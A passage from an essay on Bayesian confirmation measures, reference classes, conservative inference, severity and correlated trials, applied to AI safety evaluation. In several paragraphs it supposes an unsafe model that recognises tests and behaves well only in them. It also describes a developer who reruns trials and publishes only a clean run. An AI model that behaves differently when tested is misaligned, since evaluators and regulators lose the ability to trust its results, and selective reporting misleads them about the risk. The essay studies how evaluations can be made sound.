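Bayesians usually respond that the evidence supports the combined claim less than it supports the text claim alone. Hawthorne and Fitelson (2004), in *Re-solving Irrelevant Conjunction with Probabilistic Independence*, proved that this is true for the difference and the likelihood ratio. In the example, the difference falls from 0.23 for the text claim to 0.11 for the combined claim, the likelihood ratio from 2.69 to 1.72, and Z from 0.46 to 0.15. But the ratio measure is 1.46 for both claims, and Hawthorne and Fitelson showed that it is always equal in such cases. A developer who reported only the ratio measure would be presenting the combined claim as equally well supported, even though the tests never used an image.

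In *The Problem of Measure Sensitivity Redux*, Brössel (2013) asked whether any measure makes all the important arguments work. He checked nine measures against six requirements drawn from four prominent arguments. The table gives his results for the four measures used here, with two closely related requirements merged.

| Requirement | Difference | Ratio | Likelihood ratio | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
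| Favourable evidence supports a claim more than the same claim with an irrelevant addition | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Unfavourable evidence counts against a claim more than against the same claim with an irrelevant addition | yes | no | yes | no |
| Evidence that leaves a hypothesis more probable confirms it more | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Proof gets the maximum score and refutation the minimum | no | no | yes | yes |
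| If evidence leaves two hypotheses about equally probable, it confirms the more informative one more | yes | yes | no | no |

Brössel proved that no measure can meet all the requirements, because the requirement about proof contradicts the one about informativeness. Suppose an evaluator learns that a model refused all 520 prompts in AdvBench. This proves both that the model refused every prompt and that it refused at least half of them. If proven claims always get the maximum score, these two get the same score. But the first claim is more informative because it rules out more possibilities, so under the informativeness requirement it must score higher.

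Philosophers have argued for both requirements. Fitelson wants proof to score highest because he treats confirmation as an extension of deductive logic. Franz Huber proposed the informativeness requirement, arguing that a measure that meets it, along with some other conditions, leads people towards the most informative true theories. Anyone who insists on a single measure has to give up at least one of these arguments.

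### The case for the likelihood ratio

In 2009 the philosopher José Zalabardo defended the likelihood ratio with examples, which Roche reports and disputes in *Confirmation, increase in probability, and partial discrimination*. One example counts against measuring confirmation by the difference between the probabilities with and without the evidence. It compares two cases. In one, inspectors find a flaw in a type of aircraft that raises its chance of crashing on a single flight from 1 in a billion to 1 in 100. In the other, bad weather raises a soldier's chance of dying in a glider landing from 26% to 27%. Both probabilities rise by about one percentage point, but Zalabardo thinks the flaw is much stronger evidence for a crash than the weather is for the soldier's death.

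Zalabardo argues against the ratio measure with an example about medical symptoms. Suppose wheezing is as common among people with asthma as weight loss is among people with lung cancer, but rarer among people without asthma than weight loss is among people without lung cancer. Zalabardo concludes that wheezing is better evidence for asthma than weight loss is for lung cancer, however common the two diseases are. The likelihood ratio always gives this verdict, but the ratio measure sometimes does not. In a safety evaluation, a false positive is an unsafe model that passes. By Zalabardo's reasoning, if acceptable models are equally likely to pass two evaluations, a pass is stronger evidence on the one that unsafe models are less likely to pass.

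Roche answers with examples that point the other way. In one, the aircraft's chance of crashing still rises from one in a billion to 1 in 100, but the soldier's chance of dying rises from 1 in 100 to 99 in 100. The likelihood ratio is about 10 million for the aircraft and 9,801 for the soldier. Roche finds it more natural to say that the soldier's evidence confirmed more, since it turned an unlikely death into a nearly certain one. The difference measure also gives this result, because the probability rises by 0.98 for the soldier and by about 0.01 for the aircraft. Intuitions about cases don't settle the matter, because each side can choose numbers that favour its own measure.

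The argument from proof does not depend on such intuitions. Suppose an evaluator had a test that no unsafe model could pass, so that a pass would prove the model acceptable. If the evaluator was already 99% sure the model was acceptable, the difference would be 0.01 and the ratio 1.01. Both are far below the 0.13 and 2.30 that come from 10,000 clean trials of a model the evaluator initially thought 10% likely to be acceptable, even though that model is still probably unsafe. The likelihood ratio avoids this result because it is infinite for a proof, whatever the prior.

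Another reason to prefer the likelihood ratio is that it helps us say how much stronger one result is than another. In *Confirmation Measures and Sensitivity*, Vassend (2014) argues that the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is the only good candidate for a scale on which distances between scores are meaningful, as they are for temperature. In the running example, every 10,000 clean trials add about 1 to that logarithm if the trials are conditionally independent, which makes results easy to combine.

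The likelihood ratio depends on prior beliefs more than the constant column in the first table suggests. The example assumes a single harm rate for unsafe models. Suppose instead that an unsafe model might do harm once in 1,000 uses or once in 100,000. Then its chance of passing depends on how probable the evaluator thinks each rate is. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is 10.9 if the evaluator puts 90% on the higher rate, and 1.2 if the evaluator puts 90% on the lower rate. The ratio still doesn't depend on the probability that the model is unsafe, but it depends heavily on the evaluator's beliefs about how often an unsafe model would do harm.

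### The cases for the ratio and for Z

Milne (1996), in *log[P(h/eb)/P(h/b)] Is the One True Measure of Confirmation*, defended the ratio measure with a proof rather than examples. He set out five conditions that he thought any measure should meet and proved that only the logarithm of the ratio meets them all. That logarithm is the formula in his title, where *b* stands for background knowledge. One condition is that if two hypotheses make the evidence equally probable, the evidence confirms them equally.

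That condition produces the tie in the image example. A model that is acceptable with text has a 0.990 chance of passing the text trials, whether or not it is also acceptable with images. The pass is therefore equally probable under the text claim and the combined claim, so Milne's condition requires the same score for both. Anyone who finds the tie unacceptable has a reason to reject the condition.

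Huber (2008), in *Milne's Argument for the Log-Ratio Measure*, showed that a slight change to Milne's conditions makes the logarithm of the likelihood ratio the only measure that meets them. This measure and Milne's both compare the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, here 0.990, with a baseline. Milne's baseline is the overall probability of the evidence, which varies with the evaluator's trust. Huber replaced it with the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is false, here 0.368. He concluded that such proofs describe what a measure focuses on but don't establish what people ought to focus on.

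Crupi and colleagues derived Z by correcting other measures. They proved that of the eight measures on their list, only one, which always ranks evidence in the same order as the likelihood ratio, scores every proof above all evidence short of proof. They then divided each of the other seven by the score it would have given a proof. For a model trusted at 90%, the clean result raises the probability by 0.060 and a proof would have raised it by 0.10, so the result achieves 60% of the possible increase. The ratio of the new probability to the old exceeds its neutral value of 1 by 0.067, compared with 0.111 for a proof, which is again 60%. After this correction, all seven measures equal Z.

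Seven formulas turn into Z, which gives it more support than if its inventors had simply proposed it. But this doesn't show that Z is better than the likelihood ratio, which needed no repair. If the text trials had turned up a harm, Z would also, oddly, count it equally against "acceptable with text" and "acceptable with text and images", even though it gives these claims different scores after a pass.

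### Choosing a measure for a purpose

Some philosophers doubt that there is a single correct measure of confirmation. James Joyce holds that the ratio and the likelihood ratio measure two different relationships between evidence and hypothesis, both important. Brössel finds this pluralism attractive, and quotes Carnap on scientific disputes that "evaporated into nothing" once the parties noticed that they had been using one word for two concepts. But Brössel adds that pluralists still have to show which measures capture something important, since otherwise any formula would count as a measure of confirmation.

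Roche starts by treating the likelihood ratio as a measure of how well evidence discriminates between a hypothesis and its negation. He imagines someone choosing between two tests for a disease. Both always detect it, but the first gives a false alarm for 1 in 10 healthy people and the second for 1 in 20. Other things being equal, the second test is better, however common the disease is.

An evaluator who compares two test suites should also use the likelihood ratio, because the other measures can confuse the quality of the suite with how much the model was already trusted. Suppose a clean result has a likelihood ratio of 2.69 on a suite of 10,000 trials and 7.2 on a suite of 20,000. Running the shorter suite on a model trusted at 50% gives a difference of 0.23, a ratio of 1.46 and a Z of 0.46. Running the longer suite on a model trusted at 99% gives a difference of only 0.009 and a ratio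 of 1.009, so it looks worse than the shorter suite by both measures. Running the longer suite on a model trusted at 10% gives a Z of 0.38, so it looks worse by Z.

The score for a pass can also mislead about a separate question, whether the test is worth running. For the model trusted at 99%, a pass adds only 0.6 percentage points, but at least one harm in the same 10,000 trials would have lowered the probability that the model is acceptable to 61%. In *Confirmation, increase in probability, and the likelihood ratio measure*, Roche discusses a measure that takes both possible results into account. It subtracts P(*H* | not *E*), the probability of the hypothesis if the evidence had not occurred, from P(*H* | *E*), which gives 0.39 here. Joyce regards this measure and the ordinary difference as equally legitimate, and suited to somewhat different purposes.

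A release decision depends on how probable it is that the model is acceptable, which Carnap called firmness, and on the consequences of being wrong. If a developer requires 95% confidence, a pass changes the decision only when the evaluator's confidence before the test was between about 88% and 95%. None of the four measures peaks in that range. The ratio is highest when prior confidence is lowest, Z is highest when it is highest, and the difference is greatest when it is 38%. The likelihood ratio is the same at every level of prior confidence.

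Favorable and unfavorable results can also lead to the same decision. An evaluator who starts at 90% confidence and sees a clean result ends at 96%, and one who starts at 99.9% and sees a single harm in the 10,000 trials also ends at about 96%. On every measure, the clean result supports the model and the harm is evidence against it, but both evaluators have nearly the same reason to release it. Hawthorne and Fitelson warn against the reverse mistake of reading "more probable given the evidence" as "better confirmed", since evidence can lower the probability of one hypothesis and still leave it more probable than another whose probability it has raised.

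The choice of measure does not change the posterior probability, because each measure only describes the step from prior to posterior. An evaluator who starts at 50% reaches 73% whether they add the difference of 0.23, multiply by the ratio of 1.46, remove 46% of the doubt, or multiply the odds by 2.69. If two evaluators agree on how likely each kind of model was to pass the same 10,000 trials, but one ends at 23% and the other at 96%, their disagreement comes entirely from their priors.

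## What if nobody knows the base rate?

Two evaluators who start out 10% and 90% sure that a model is acceptable need evidence about which of them is closer to the truth. A car insurer could settle such a dispute by looking up how many similar drivers had accidents last year, but AI evaluators have no comparable records. Navaie (2026) notes in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that alignment research, which tries to keep capable systems' goals and behaviour compatible with human values, lacks the actuarial data that would make a numerical safety threshold meaningful.

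### Which earlier models count

Suppose that all nine of a developer's earlier models turned out to be acceptable, as did 60 of 100 models from all developers and one of the only two models trained with the newest method. The developer's tenth model, trained with that method, belongs with all three groups.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, use a standard rule for such records. If an observer starts with no idea how often a development method succeeds and then sees it succeed *n* times out of *n*, the chance that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). For nine out of nine, that is 91%. The general rule adds one success and one failure to any record, which gives 60% for the industry and 50% for the new method. A clean result with a likelihood ratio of 2.69 raises these to 96%, 80% and 73%. If the developer requires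 95% confidence before release, the model passes only when the nine-out-of-nine record is used.

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Any individual case belongs to many classes, and its probability seems to depend on which class we put it in. Narrower classes are more relevant but have fewer members, and the class of models exactly like this one has no earlier members.

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem affects versions of all the main interpretations of probability, including the one that treats probabilities as degrees of belief, and not just the frequency interpretation, as people often assume. Some versions avoid the problem, but he calls these "no-theory" theories, because they leave it unclear why probability should guide what we do. An evaluator who says "90% is simply how confident I am" avoids choosing a class,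 but gives a regulator no reason to act on that number if any consistent set of beliefs is permissible. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) likewise concludes that calling a probability a degree of belief doesn't solve the problem, because we still need to know which objective considerations should constrain the belief.

*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone who predicts many individual probabilities at once, but can't solve it for a single case. An evaluator deciding whether to release one new model has only a single case.

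Engineers met the same problem when they relied on "proven" technologies and methods. Littlewood and Strigini distinguish two errors in arguing from past products to a new one. The past products may be an unrepresentative sample of their class, or the new product may not belong to that class because it has an important feature that none of the others had. They ask whether building software to land an aircraft automatically is similar to building software to fly it, and answer that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity. Similarity is at least as hard to judge for an AI model that can operate a computer when all its predecessors could only chat.

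A developer's record of past models is also uncertain. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, point out that nobody knows for certain that a past product was free of faults, only that it survived scrutiny and long use. If a developer counts all nine of its past models as acceptable, some may have done harm that nobody noticed.

### Three ways to spread belief over harm rates

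Even if everyone agreed on the probability that the model is unsafe, the likelihood ratio would still depend on how likely they think each possible harm rate is for an unsafe model. A fuller treatment replaces the labels "safe" and "unsafe" with a probability distribution over every possible harm rate *p*.

The evaluator can then ask how likely the model is to get through its first day, or 1,000,000 uses, without harm. For any prior, the chance of *m* clean uses after *n* clean trials is:

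P(next *m* clean | first *n* clean) = P(*n* + *m* clean) / P(*n* clean)

Each probability on the right is the average of (1 − *p*) raised to the number of uses, weighted by the prior.

One evaluator starts by treating every harm rate *p* from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The chance that *n* independent uses all go without harm is then the average of (1 − *p*)ⁿ over that range, which is 1/(*n* + 1). After 10,000 passed tests, the chance that a day with 1,000,000 uses has no harm is 1/1,010,001 divided by 1/10,001, or about 1%.

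Another evaluator doesn't know even the order of magnitude of the rate, and gives equal probability to each factor of ten between one in a billion and 1. The weight on each rate *p* is then proportional to 1/*p*. The integral of (1 − *p*)ⁿ/*p* over this range is close to ln(10⁹) − ln *n* − 0.577, as long as *n* is far below a billion. This is 10.94 for the 10,000 trials and 6.32 for 1,010,000 uses, which is the trials plus a day of 1,000,000 uses. The probability of a clean day after clean trials is therefore 6.32/10.94, or 58%. The prior covers nine factors of ten, of which the clean trials leave the equivalent of about 4.75, and a clean day as well would leave about 2.75.

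A third evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that the harm never happens, and spreads the other 90% evenly over harm rates from 0 to 1. The probability of 10,000 clean trials is then 0.1 + 0.9/10,001, and the probability of those trials followed by a million clean uses is 0.1 + 0.9/1,010,001. Dividing the second by the first gives a 99.9% chance that the million uses are all clean, given the clean trials.

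| Prior over harm rates | Chance of a clean day before any tests | Chance of a clean day after 10,000 clean trials |
|---|---|---|
| Even from 0 to 1 | 0.0001% | 1% |
| Even over factors of ten, from one in a billion to 1 | 31% | 58% |
| 10% on exactly zero, the rest even from 0 to 1 | 10% | 99.9% |

For comparison, the two-rate example with even starting odds gives 27%. No starting odds can raise that above 37%, because a model that does harm on average once in 1,000,000 uses gets through 1,000,000 uses without harm only 37% of the time.

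None of these priors is easy to defend. The even spread from 0 to 1 implies a 99% chance that the model does harm more than once in 100 uses. Winkler and colleagues found the same defect in the radiology example.

The result from the prior over factors of ten depends heavily on the lowest rate it includes. If that rate is one in ten million instead of one in a billion, the chance of a clean day falls from 58% to 29%. If it is one in a trillion, the chance rises to 74%. As the lowest rate approaches zero, the chance approaches 100%, however few clean trials there were. The evaluator has no test data about rates that low, so they have to assume where the range ends.

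The high confidence in the last row comes from a pessimistic prior. The evaluator expects the harm to be common if it is possible at all, in which case the chance of 10,000 clean trials is only 1 in 10,001. Passing all 10,000 therefore multiplies the odds that the harm never happens by 10,001. Strigini and Povyakalo warn that a prior that makes a system look bad before testing can make it look excellent after a few successes. Evaluators therefore can't make an assessment cautious just by starting with a pessimistic prior.

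### An even chance of another run as long

Littlewood and Strigini had this problem in 1993, when they asked what 1,000 hours without a failure reveal about safety-critical software. They assumed a constant failure rate of λ per hour, so that the chance of surviving *t* hours is e^(−λ*t*). For an observer with no prior knowledge, they treated every value of λ from zero upward as equally likely. After *t*₀ hours without failure, the chance of surviving another *t* hours is then:

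*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

If *t* equals *t*₀, this probability is one half, so a period without failure supports only an even chance of another failure-free period of the same length. An observer would need to see a billion hours without failure to conclude that the median time to failure is a billion hours.

The first row of the table uses nearly the same prior, so the result for hours also applies to trials. After 10,000 clean trials, there is a 50% chance that the next 10,000 will all be clean. A 50% chance of a clean day would require 1 million clean trials, and a 99% chance would require 99 million.

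The 50% depends on that prior. To represent "total ignorance", Littlewood and Strigini first considered giving each rate λ a weight proportional to 1/λ. The prior over factors of ten takes this form when its range has no lower limit. They rejected it because it doesn't yield usable predictions when there have been no failures. They chose the even spread because it yields usable predictions in that case, though they conceded that it was "rather unrealistic".

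They therefore also considered observers with real prior beliefs, which they represented with a flexible family of curves called gamma distributions. They asked what someone would have to believe before the test to conclude, after 1,000 hours without failure, that the median time to failure was a million hours. In one example, the observer already gave the software a 45.8% chance of surviving a million hours, and the test raised this only to 50%. They concluded that anyone who believes after such a short test that a system can run for a million hours without failure must have believed it at the start.

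That conclusion is too strong. Suppose an observer gives the software a 50% chance of surviving 1,000 hours and a 25% chance of surviving a million. Once the software has survived 1,000 hours, its chance of reaching a million is 25/50, or one half, so the observer's median has gone from 1,000 hours to a million. A gamma distribution can represent these beliefs. The formula for the chance of a clean day divides the prior chance of surviving both the test and the period after it by the prior chance of surviving the test. A pass can therefore raise confidence a great deal only if the observer thought the software would probably fail. A developer who expected a model to pass can't claim much new confidence about its future from the result.

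In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini looked back on their earlier work. They stood by its basic message but denied having set any fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. Faster computers had made much longer tests feasible, which shifted the doubt to whether the testing equipment was trustworthy and whether the program checking the outputs judged them correctly.

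### Conservative Bayesian inference

An assessor who can't defend a complete prior can state only the beliefs they can defend, then work out the worst conclusion consistent with them. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced this method, called conservative Bayesian inference. One of its examples was the licensing of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor in the early 1990s. Experts couldn't agree that the reactor's protection software would fail at most once in 10,000 demands, so the regulators accepted the weaker claim of at most once in 1,000. Some people seemed to reason that if they were fairly confident of the stronger claim, they could treat the weaker one as certain. Bishop and colleagues wanted to know when that reasoning is legitimate.

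Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) point out in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that an assessor who has to give a complete prior, a full curve over all failure rates, adds assumptions that go beyond what he or she knows. These may do no harm when the data contain plenty of failures, but with few or none the conclusion is very sensitive to them. Strigini and Povyakalo add that experts judge probabilities well mainly when they make many predictions and soon learn the results, as weather forecasters do, but few software experts have had that practice.

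In the version Zhao and colleagues use, the assessor supplies one confidence statement. For the running example, suppose it is "I am 90% sure that the harm rate is at most 1 in 1,000,000". After 10,000 clean trials, the assessor wants to know how confident to be that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000. Infinitely many priors are consistent with the statement, and the method finds the one that gives the lowest confidence.

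The 90% can lie anywhere from zero to 1 in 1,000,000. It does least for the claim at the top of that range, where a clean result is least likely, so the worst prior puts all of it there. The other 10% must lie above 1 in 1,000,000. Any of it placed between there and 1 in 10,000 would make the claim true, so the worst prior puts it above 1 in 10,000. The higher it goes, though, the more of it the clean result eliminates, so it sits only just above 1 in 10,000. The lowest possible confidence is then:

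(0.9 × 0.990) / (0.9 × 0.990 + 0.1 × 0.368) = 96%

This is the running example's calculation for an evaluator who starts at 90%. Comparing just two harm rates is a simplification, but it also gives a minimum confidence that holds for every prior consistent with the assessor's statement. However, the 96% is confidence only that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000, which is a weaker claim than at most 1 in 1,000,000. For the stronger claim, the worst prior puts the doubtful 10% just above 1 in 1,000,000, where a clean result is practically as likely as it is just below. The guaranteed confidence then stays at 90%, however many clean trials there are.

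Bishop and colleagues asked instead about the chance of failure on the next demand. They considered an expert who is 99% sure that a system's failure rate is at most 1 in 2,000. Before any testing, the worst prior consistent with that belief gives the other 1% to a system that always fails, which makes the chance of failure on the next demand about 1 in 95. A single success would rule out such a system, so once there are successes, the worst prior moves the 1% to a lower failure rate. After 50 successes, the worst-case chance of failure is about 1 in 1,750. It never falls below 1 in 2,000, because the worst prior puts the full 99% at exactly that rate. To get a lower figure, the expert has to give some probability to a much lower rate or to a system with no faults.

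Strigini and Povyakalo took that last belief as their starting point. Their assessor states only a probability *P* that the failure rate is exactly zero. The worst prior for surviving future use puts everything else on a single rate *q*, so the chance of *m* clean uses after *n* clean trials is:

[*P* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [*P* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ]

The assessor then finds the *q* that makes the chance of a clean day as small as possible. This worst *q* lies between very high rates, which the trials would have exposed, and very low ones, which make harm unlikely during the day. With *P* at 10%, 10,000 clean trials and a day of 1,000,000 uses, it is about 1 in 146,000. A model with that rate passes the trials 93% of the time and then does harm about seven times on its first day. The chance of a clean day is therefore at least 10.7%.

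The third evaluator in the earlier table also gave a 10% probability to a rate of zero and ended up 99.9% sure of a clean day. Almost all of that confidence came from how the evaluator spread the other 90%, a choice the evidence didn't support. The guaranteed confidence is low mainly because the test is short compared with a day's use. Even an evaluator who starts with a 90% probability on zero is guaranteed only 90.5% confidence in a clean day. With 1,000,000 clean trials, the guarantee rises to 48% for an evaluator who starts at 10%, and to 97% for one who starts at 90%.

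Each of these priors is the worst for only one question, so an assessor who changes the question has to find the worst prior again. Bishop and colleagues warn against using the conservative chance of failure on one demand to calculate the chance of failure over a system's lifetime, because another prior may give a worse answer for the lifetime.

Somebody also has to justify the beliefs that go into the method. Zhao and colleagues suggest taking the initial confidence from the fraction of similar systems, with similar evidence behind them, that turned out to be free of safety faults. It is a real improvement that the assessor has to defend only one number from the record instead of a whole curve, but this still requires a reference class, and "similar" is as hard to define as before.

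Assigning a probability to a harm rate of exactly zero is harder still to justify. Strigini and Povyakalo think that careful development can sometimes produce fault-free software if the product is simple. A language model isn't simple, and it picks its words partly at random, so a rate of exactly zero is hard to defend for any harm that consists of text. Strigini and Povyakalo also show that a rate very close to zero can replace zero in the proof. Moving the 10% from a rate of zero to a rate of one in a billion barely changes the 10.7%, but the developer still needs a reason to believe in a rate that low. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends the method to an assessor who also doubts that the trials are independent.

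### Comparing hypotheses without priors

Likelihoodists, such as the statistician Richard Royall and the philosopher Elliott Sober, measure evidence without using priors. They hold that evidence favours one hypothesis over another when it is more probable under the first, and that the likelihood ratio measures by how much. Royall separated the question of which hypothesis the evidence favours from the questions of what to believe and what to do. On this view, answering the last two still requires priors.

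In the running example, the likelihoodist reports that the clean result favours a harm rate of 1 in 1,000,000 over a rate of 1 in 10,000 by a factor of 2.69. This is weak evidence by Royall's benchmarks, under which a ratio of 8 counts as "fairly strong" and 32 as "strong". Reaching those ratios would take about 21,000 and 35,000 clean trials, respectively. The evaluators who started at 10% and 90% can both accept the likelihoodist's report.

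The report compares two exact rates, but the evaluators want to know whether the model is "unsafe", which covers many rates. The likelihoodist can say that the result favours 1 in 1,000,000 over every rate of 1 in 10,000 or more by a factor of at least 2.69, but over 1 in 100,000 by a factor of only 1.09. Combining these factors into one for "unsafe" requires weighting the rates, and those weights are a prior. *Bayesian Confirmation Philosophy and the Tacking Paradox (iv)* raises a harder case, in which the alternative to a hypothesis is a "catchall" that includes theories nobody has thought of yet. Nobody can say how probable a clean result would be if the model were unsafe in some unimagined way.

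A clean result may also best fit an implausible hypothesis. An unsafe model that always recognises tests and behaves well in them is certain to pass, while an acceptable model passes with probability 0.990. The clean result therefore favours the deceptive model by a factor of 1.01. A likelihoodist can accept this, because the ratio doesn't mean that the deceptive model is probable. But a manager deciding on release needs to know how probable it is, which likelihoodist methods can't provide without a prior.

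### Would the test have caught the fault?

Mayo objects that the likelihood ratio, like all the other confirmation measures, measures only how well the data fit a hypothesis. Popper said that evidence counts only if it comes from a sincere attempt to refute the hypothesis, but he doubted that anyone could make this requirement precise. Mayo tries to do so with her account of severity. A claim passes a severe test if the result fits the claim and the test would probably have given a worse result had the claim been false. If the test had little chance of exposing the error, she calls the outcome "bad evidence, no test".

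By the severity standard, the developer who tests only text but claims safety for text and images hasn't put the combined claim to a severe test, because the text trials could not have exposed a fault with images. Hawthorne and Fitelson say that the combined claim gets less support than the claim about text alone, but Mayo doesn't think saying this is enough.

Severity also depends on how the developer arrived at the result. Suppose a developer runs the 10,000 trials up to five times and publishes only the first clean run. An unsafe model passes any one run with probability 0.368, so it gets at least one clean run out of five about 90% of the time. The published run looks the same as an honest one, but the chance of catching the model has fallen from 63% to 10%. To assess severity, the evaluator has to ask whether there were repeats. A Bayesian who knows about them can make the same correction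 by using the likelihood ratio for "published a clean run", which is only 1.1.

If the claim is that the harm rate is below *r*, the severity of a clean result is the chance that a model with a harm rate of exactly *r* would have produced at least one harm in the trials. The table compares severity with the guaranteed confidence of the assessor who was 90% sure beforehand that the rate was at most 1 in 1,000,000.

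| Claimed upper limit on the harm rate | Chance that 10,000 trials would expose a model at that limit | Guaranteed confidence in the claim after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.995% | 99.9995% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 96% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 90% |

The trials severely test the claim in the top row but barely test the one in the bottom row, where the assessor's 90% confidence is the same as before the tests. The two columns measure different things, and a safety report that included both would let readers see how much of the confidence came from the tests.

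Software engineers have a similar concept called "testability". *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1996) informally describes it as how likely testing is to make a faulty program fail. If evaluators knew that every unsafe model does harm in at least 1 in 1,000 uses, 10,000 clean trials would be a severe test of the claim that a model is safe. Strigini and Povyakalo object that evaluators usually can't establish such a minimum, because it is hard to show by experiment that very low failure rates are impossible. Kaur's positive controls measure something similar for one known unsafe model, but they can't establish a minimum for all unsafe models.

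Navaie argues that AI researchers should follow Popper and Mayo in treating safety claims as conjectures that must survive severe tests. Current practice seems not to meet this standard. In his pilot review of ten alignment papers, four reported worst-case or adversarial results and none cited an independent check of its central claim. The review is only a first indication, since the sample is tiny and Navaie coded it alone.

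Severity is no guide to what an evaluator should do when a severe test is out of reach, as it is for the claim in the bottom row. A developer may have good reasons, from the way it built the model, to think that the harm rate is that low. Those reasons don't count towards severity because they aren't part of the test, yet the release decision may depend on them. The catchall is also a problem for severity. An evaluator who says that 10,000 trials had a 63% chance of catching an unsafe model has to assume that the model does harm as often in tests as in use. The chance is zero if the model recognises tests and behaves safely in them.

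## What if the tests in one evaluation are not independent?

The likelihood ratio, the rule of three and the severity figures all count each of the 10,000 clean trials as a separate chance to catch an unsafe model. Real evaluations usually provide fewer separate chances than trials, because many trials partly repeat one another.

### Sources of dependence

An evaluator who samples five responses to one prompt learns much more about that prompt than about the others. The same applies to prompts that share a template and differ only in a name or a detail. The problem is at least as serious with agents, which are models that carry out a task through a series of actions such as running commands. Each step depends on the earlier ones, so an agent that has begun to act harmfully is likely to continue. Kaur's reasoning about adaptive red-team campaigns implies that a run of 100 steps counts as one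 trial.

The computers that run the model can also make tests dependent on each other. Broadwater notes that shared model state, temporary server conditions or request rate limits may cause correlations between responses that seem independent.

Trials in a group may still be independent once you know the harm rate for that prompt, template or run. But the harm rate in the running example is an average over all the groups. If you know only the average, a harm in one trial suggests that its group has a higher rate than average, which makes harm in the group's next trial more probable.

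### Why grouping makes a clean result more probable

Suppose an evaluator draws *k* groups at random and runs *m* trials in each. Let *P* be the harm rate within a group, which varies from group to group around an average of *p*. The curve (1 − *P*)ᵐ bends upwards, so its average is at least its value at the average *P* (Jensen's inequality). With E standing for the average over groups:

E[(1 − *P*)ᵐ] ≥ (1 − E[*P*])ᵐ = (1 − *p*)ᵐ

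P(all *km* trials clean) = (E[(1 − *P*)ᵐ])ᵏ ≥ (1 − *p*)ᵏᵐ

The right-hand side is the chance of a clean result if every trial is independent. The true chance is higher whenever groups have more than one trial and differ in their harm rates. For example, suppose half of all templates never lead to harm and the other half lead to harm in 20% of trials, so the average rate is 10%. Ten independent trials at that average rate are all clean 35% of the time, while ten trials from one randomly chosen template are all clean 55% of the time, mostly because the evaluator picks a harmless template half the time.

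In the running example, suppose the 10,000 prompts form 1,000 families of ten, and all ten prompts in a family always give the same result. The evaluation then has only 1,000 chances to find a harm. An unsafe model passes with probability 0.9999^1,000, or 0.905, and an acceptable one with probability 0.999. The likelihood ratio falls from 2.69 to 1.10, so an evaluator who started at even odds ends with a 52% probability that the model is acceptable, instead of 73%. Getting back to 2.69 would take 10,000 families, and adding more variants to the existing 1,000 would not raise the ratio.

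The proof assumes that the evaluator draws the groups at random. An evaluator who can list every group and test each one in proportion to its use gets the opposite result, because the test always includes the dangerous groups. With five trials from each half of the templates in the small example, the chance of ten clean trials is 33%, slightly below the 35% for independent trials. This is a good reason to spread tests over known types of request, but doing so doesn't help with types that nobody has thought of.

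### Effective sample size

Families of prompts rarely stand or fall entirely together. Statisticians describe how alike the outcomes in a group are with the intra-cluster correlation, ρ, which is 0 for independent outcomes and 1 for outcomes that always agree. For groups of average size *m*, the design effect is

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

and dividing the number of trials by it gives the effective sample size. Kaur works out two cases with ρ at 0.1. Families of ten give a design effect of 1.9, and families of 25 give 3.4, which leaves about 29% of the nominal sample.

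A correlation of 0.1 between prompts in the same family is strong when the harm is rare. If each prompt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing harm, then once one prompt in a family has done so, the chance for any other given prompt in that family rises to about 10%.

The design effect describes how grouping inflates the variance of an average, so Kaur treats its use in a likelihood ratio as a rough shortcut. She prefers the beta-binomial model, in which each family has its own harm rate, drawn from a beta distribution (a flexible curve over the range from 0 to 1). The average of the curve is the overall harm rate, and ρ sets its spread. When the harm is rare, a clean family of *m* prompts then carries as much evidence as this many independent prompts:

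1 + (1 − ρ)/(1 − ρ + ρ) + (1 − ρ)/(1 − ρ + 2ρ) + … + (1 − ρ)/(1 − ρ + (*m* − 1)ρ)

When ρ is 0.1, the first prompt in a family counts as one independent prompt, the second as 0.9, and the tenth as 0.5. The whole family of ten counts as about seven independent prompts. The table applies both methods to the running example, with 1,000 families of ten.

| Correlation within families | Effective sample size, design effect | Likelihood ratio, design effect | Effective sample size, beta-binomial | Likelihood ratio, beta-binomial |
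|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 2.69 | 10,000 | 2.69 |
| 0.1 | 5,263 | 1.68 | 6,995 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 1,818 | 1.20 | 2,929 | 1.34 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1.10 | 1,000 | 1.10 |

The shortcut overcorrects in the middle rows, but either method shows that grouping can remove most of the evidence in a clean result.

Both methods need a value for ρ, which can't be estimated from a clean result because, when every outcome is the same, the data contain no information about whether harms would have come in groups. Kaur's reporting template allows an upper bound on ρ instead of an estimate. An evaluator could base that bound on a positive control or on milder failures seen in the tests, though either may cluster differently from the harm of interest.

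### Four prompts in the Claude 2 model card

Published results often omit the data needed for this correction. In the 2023 model card for Claude 2, Anthropic reported how many prompts it had flagged (4 of 328, with five responses per prompt) but not how many responses were harmful. Kaur calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that can draw out a harmful response. Kaur considers this interval informative, but it doesn't give the harm rate per response.

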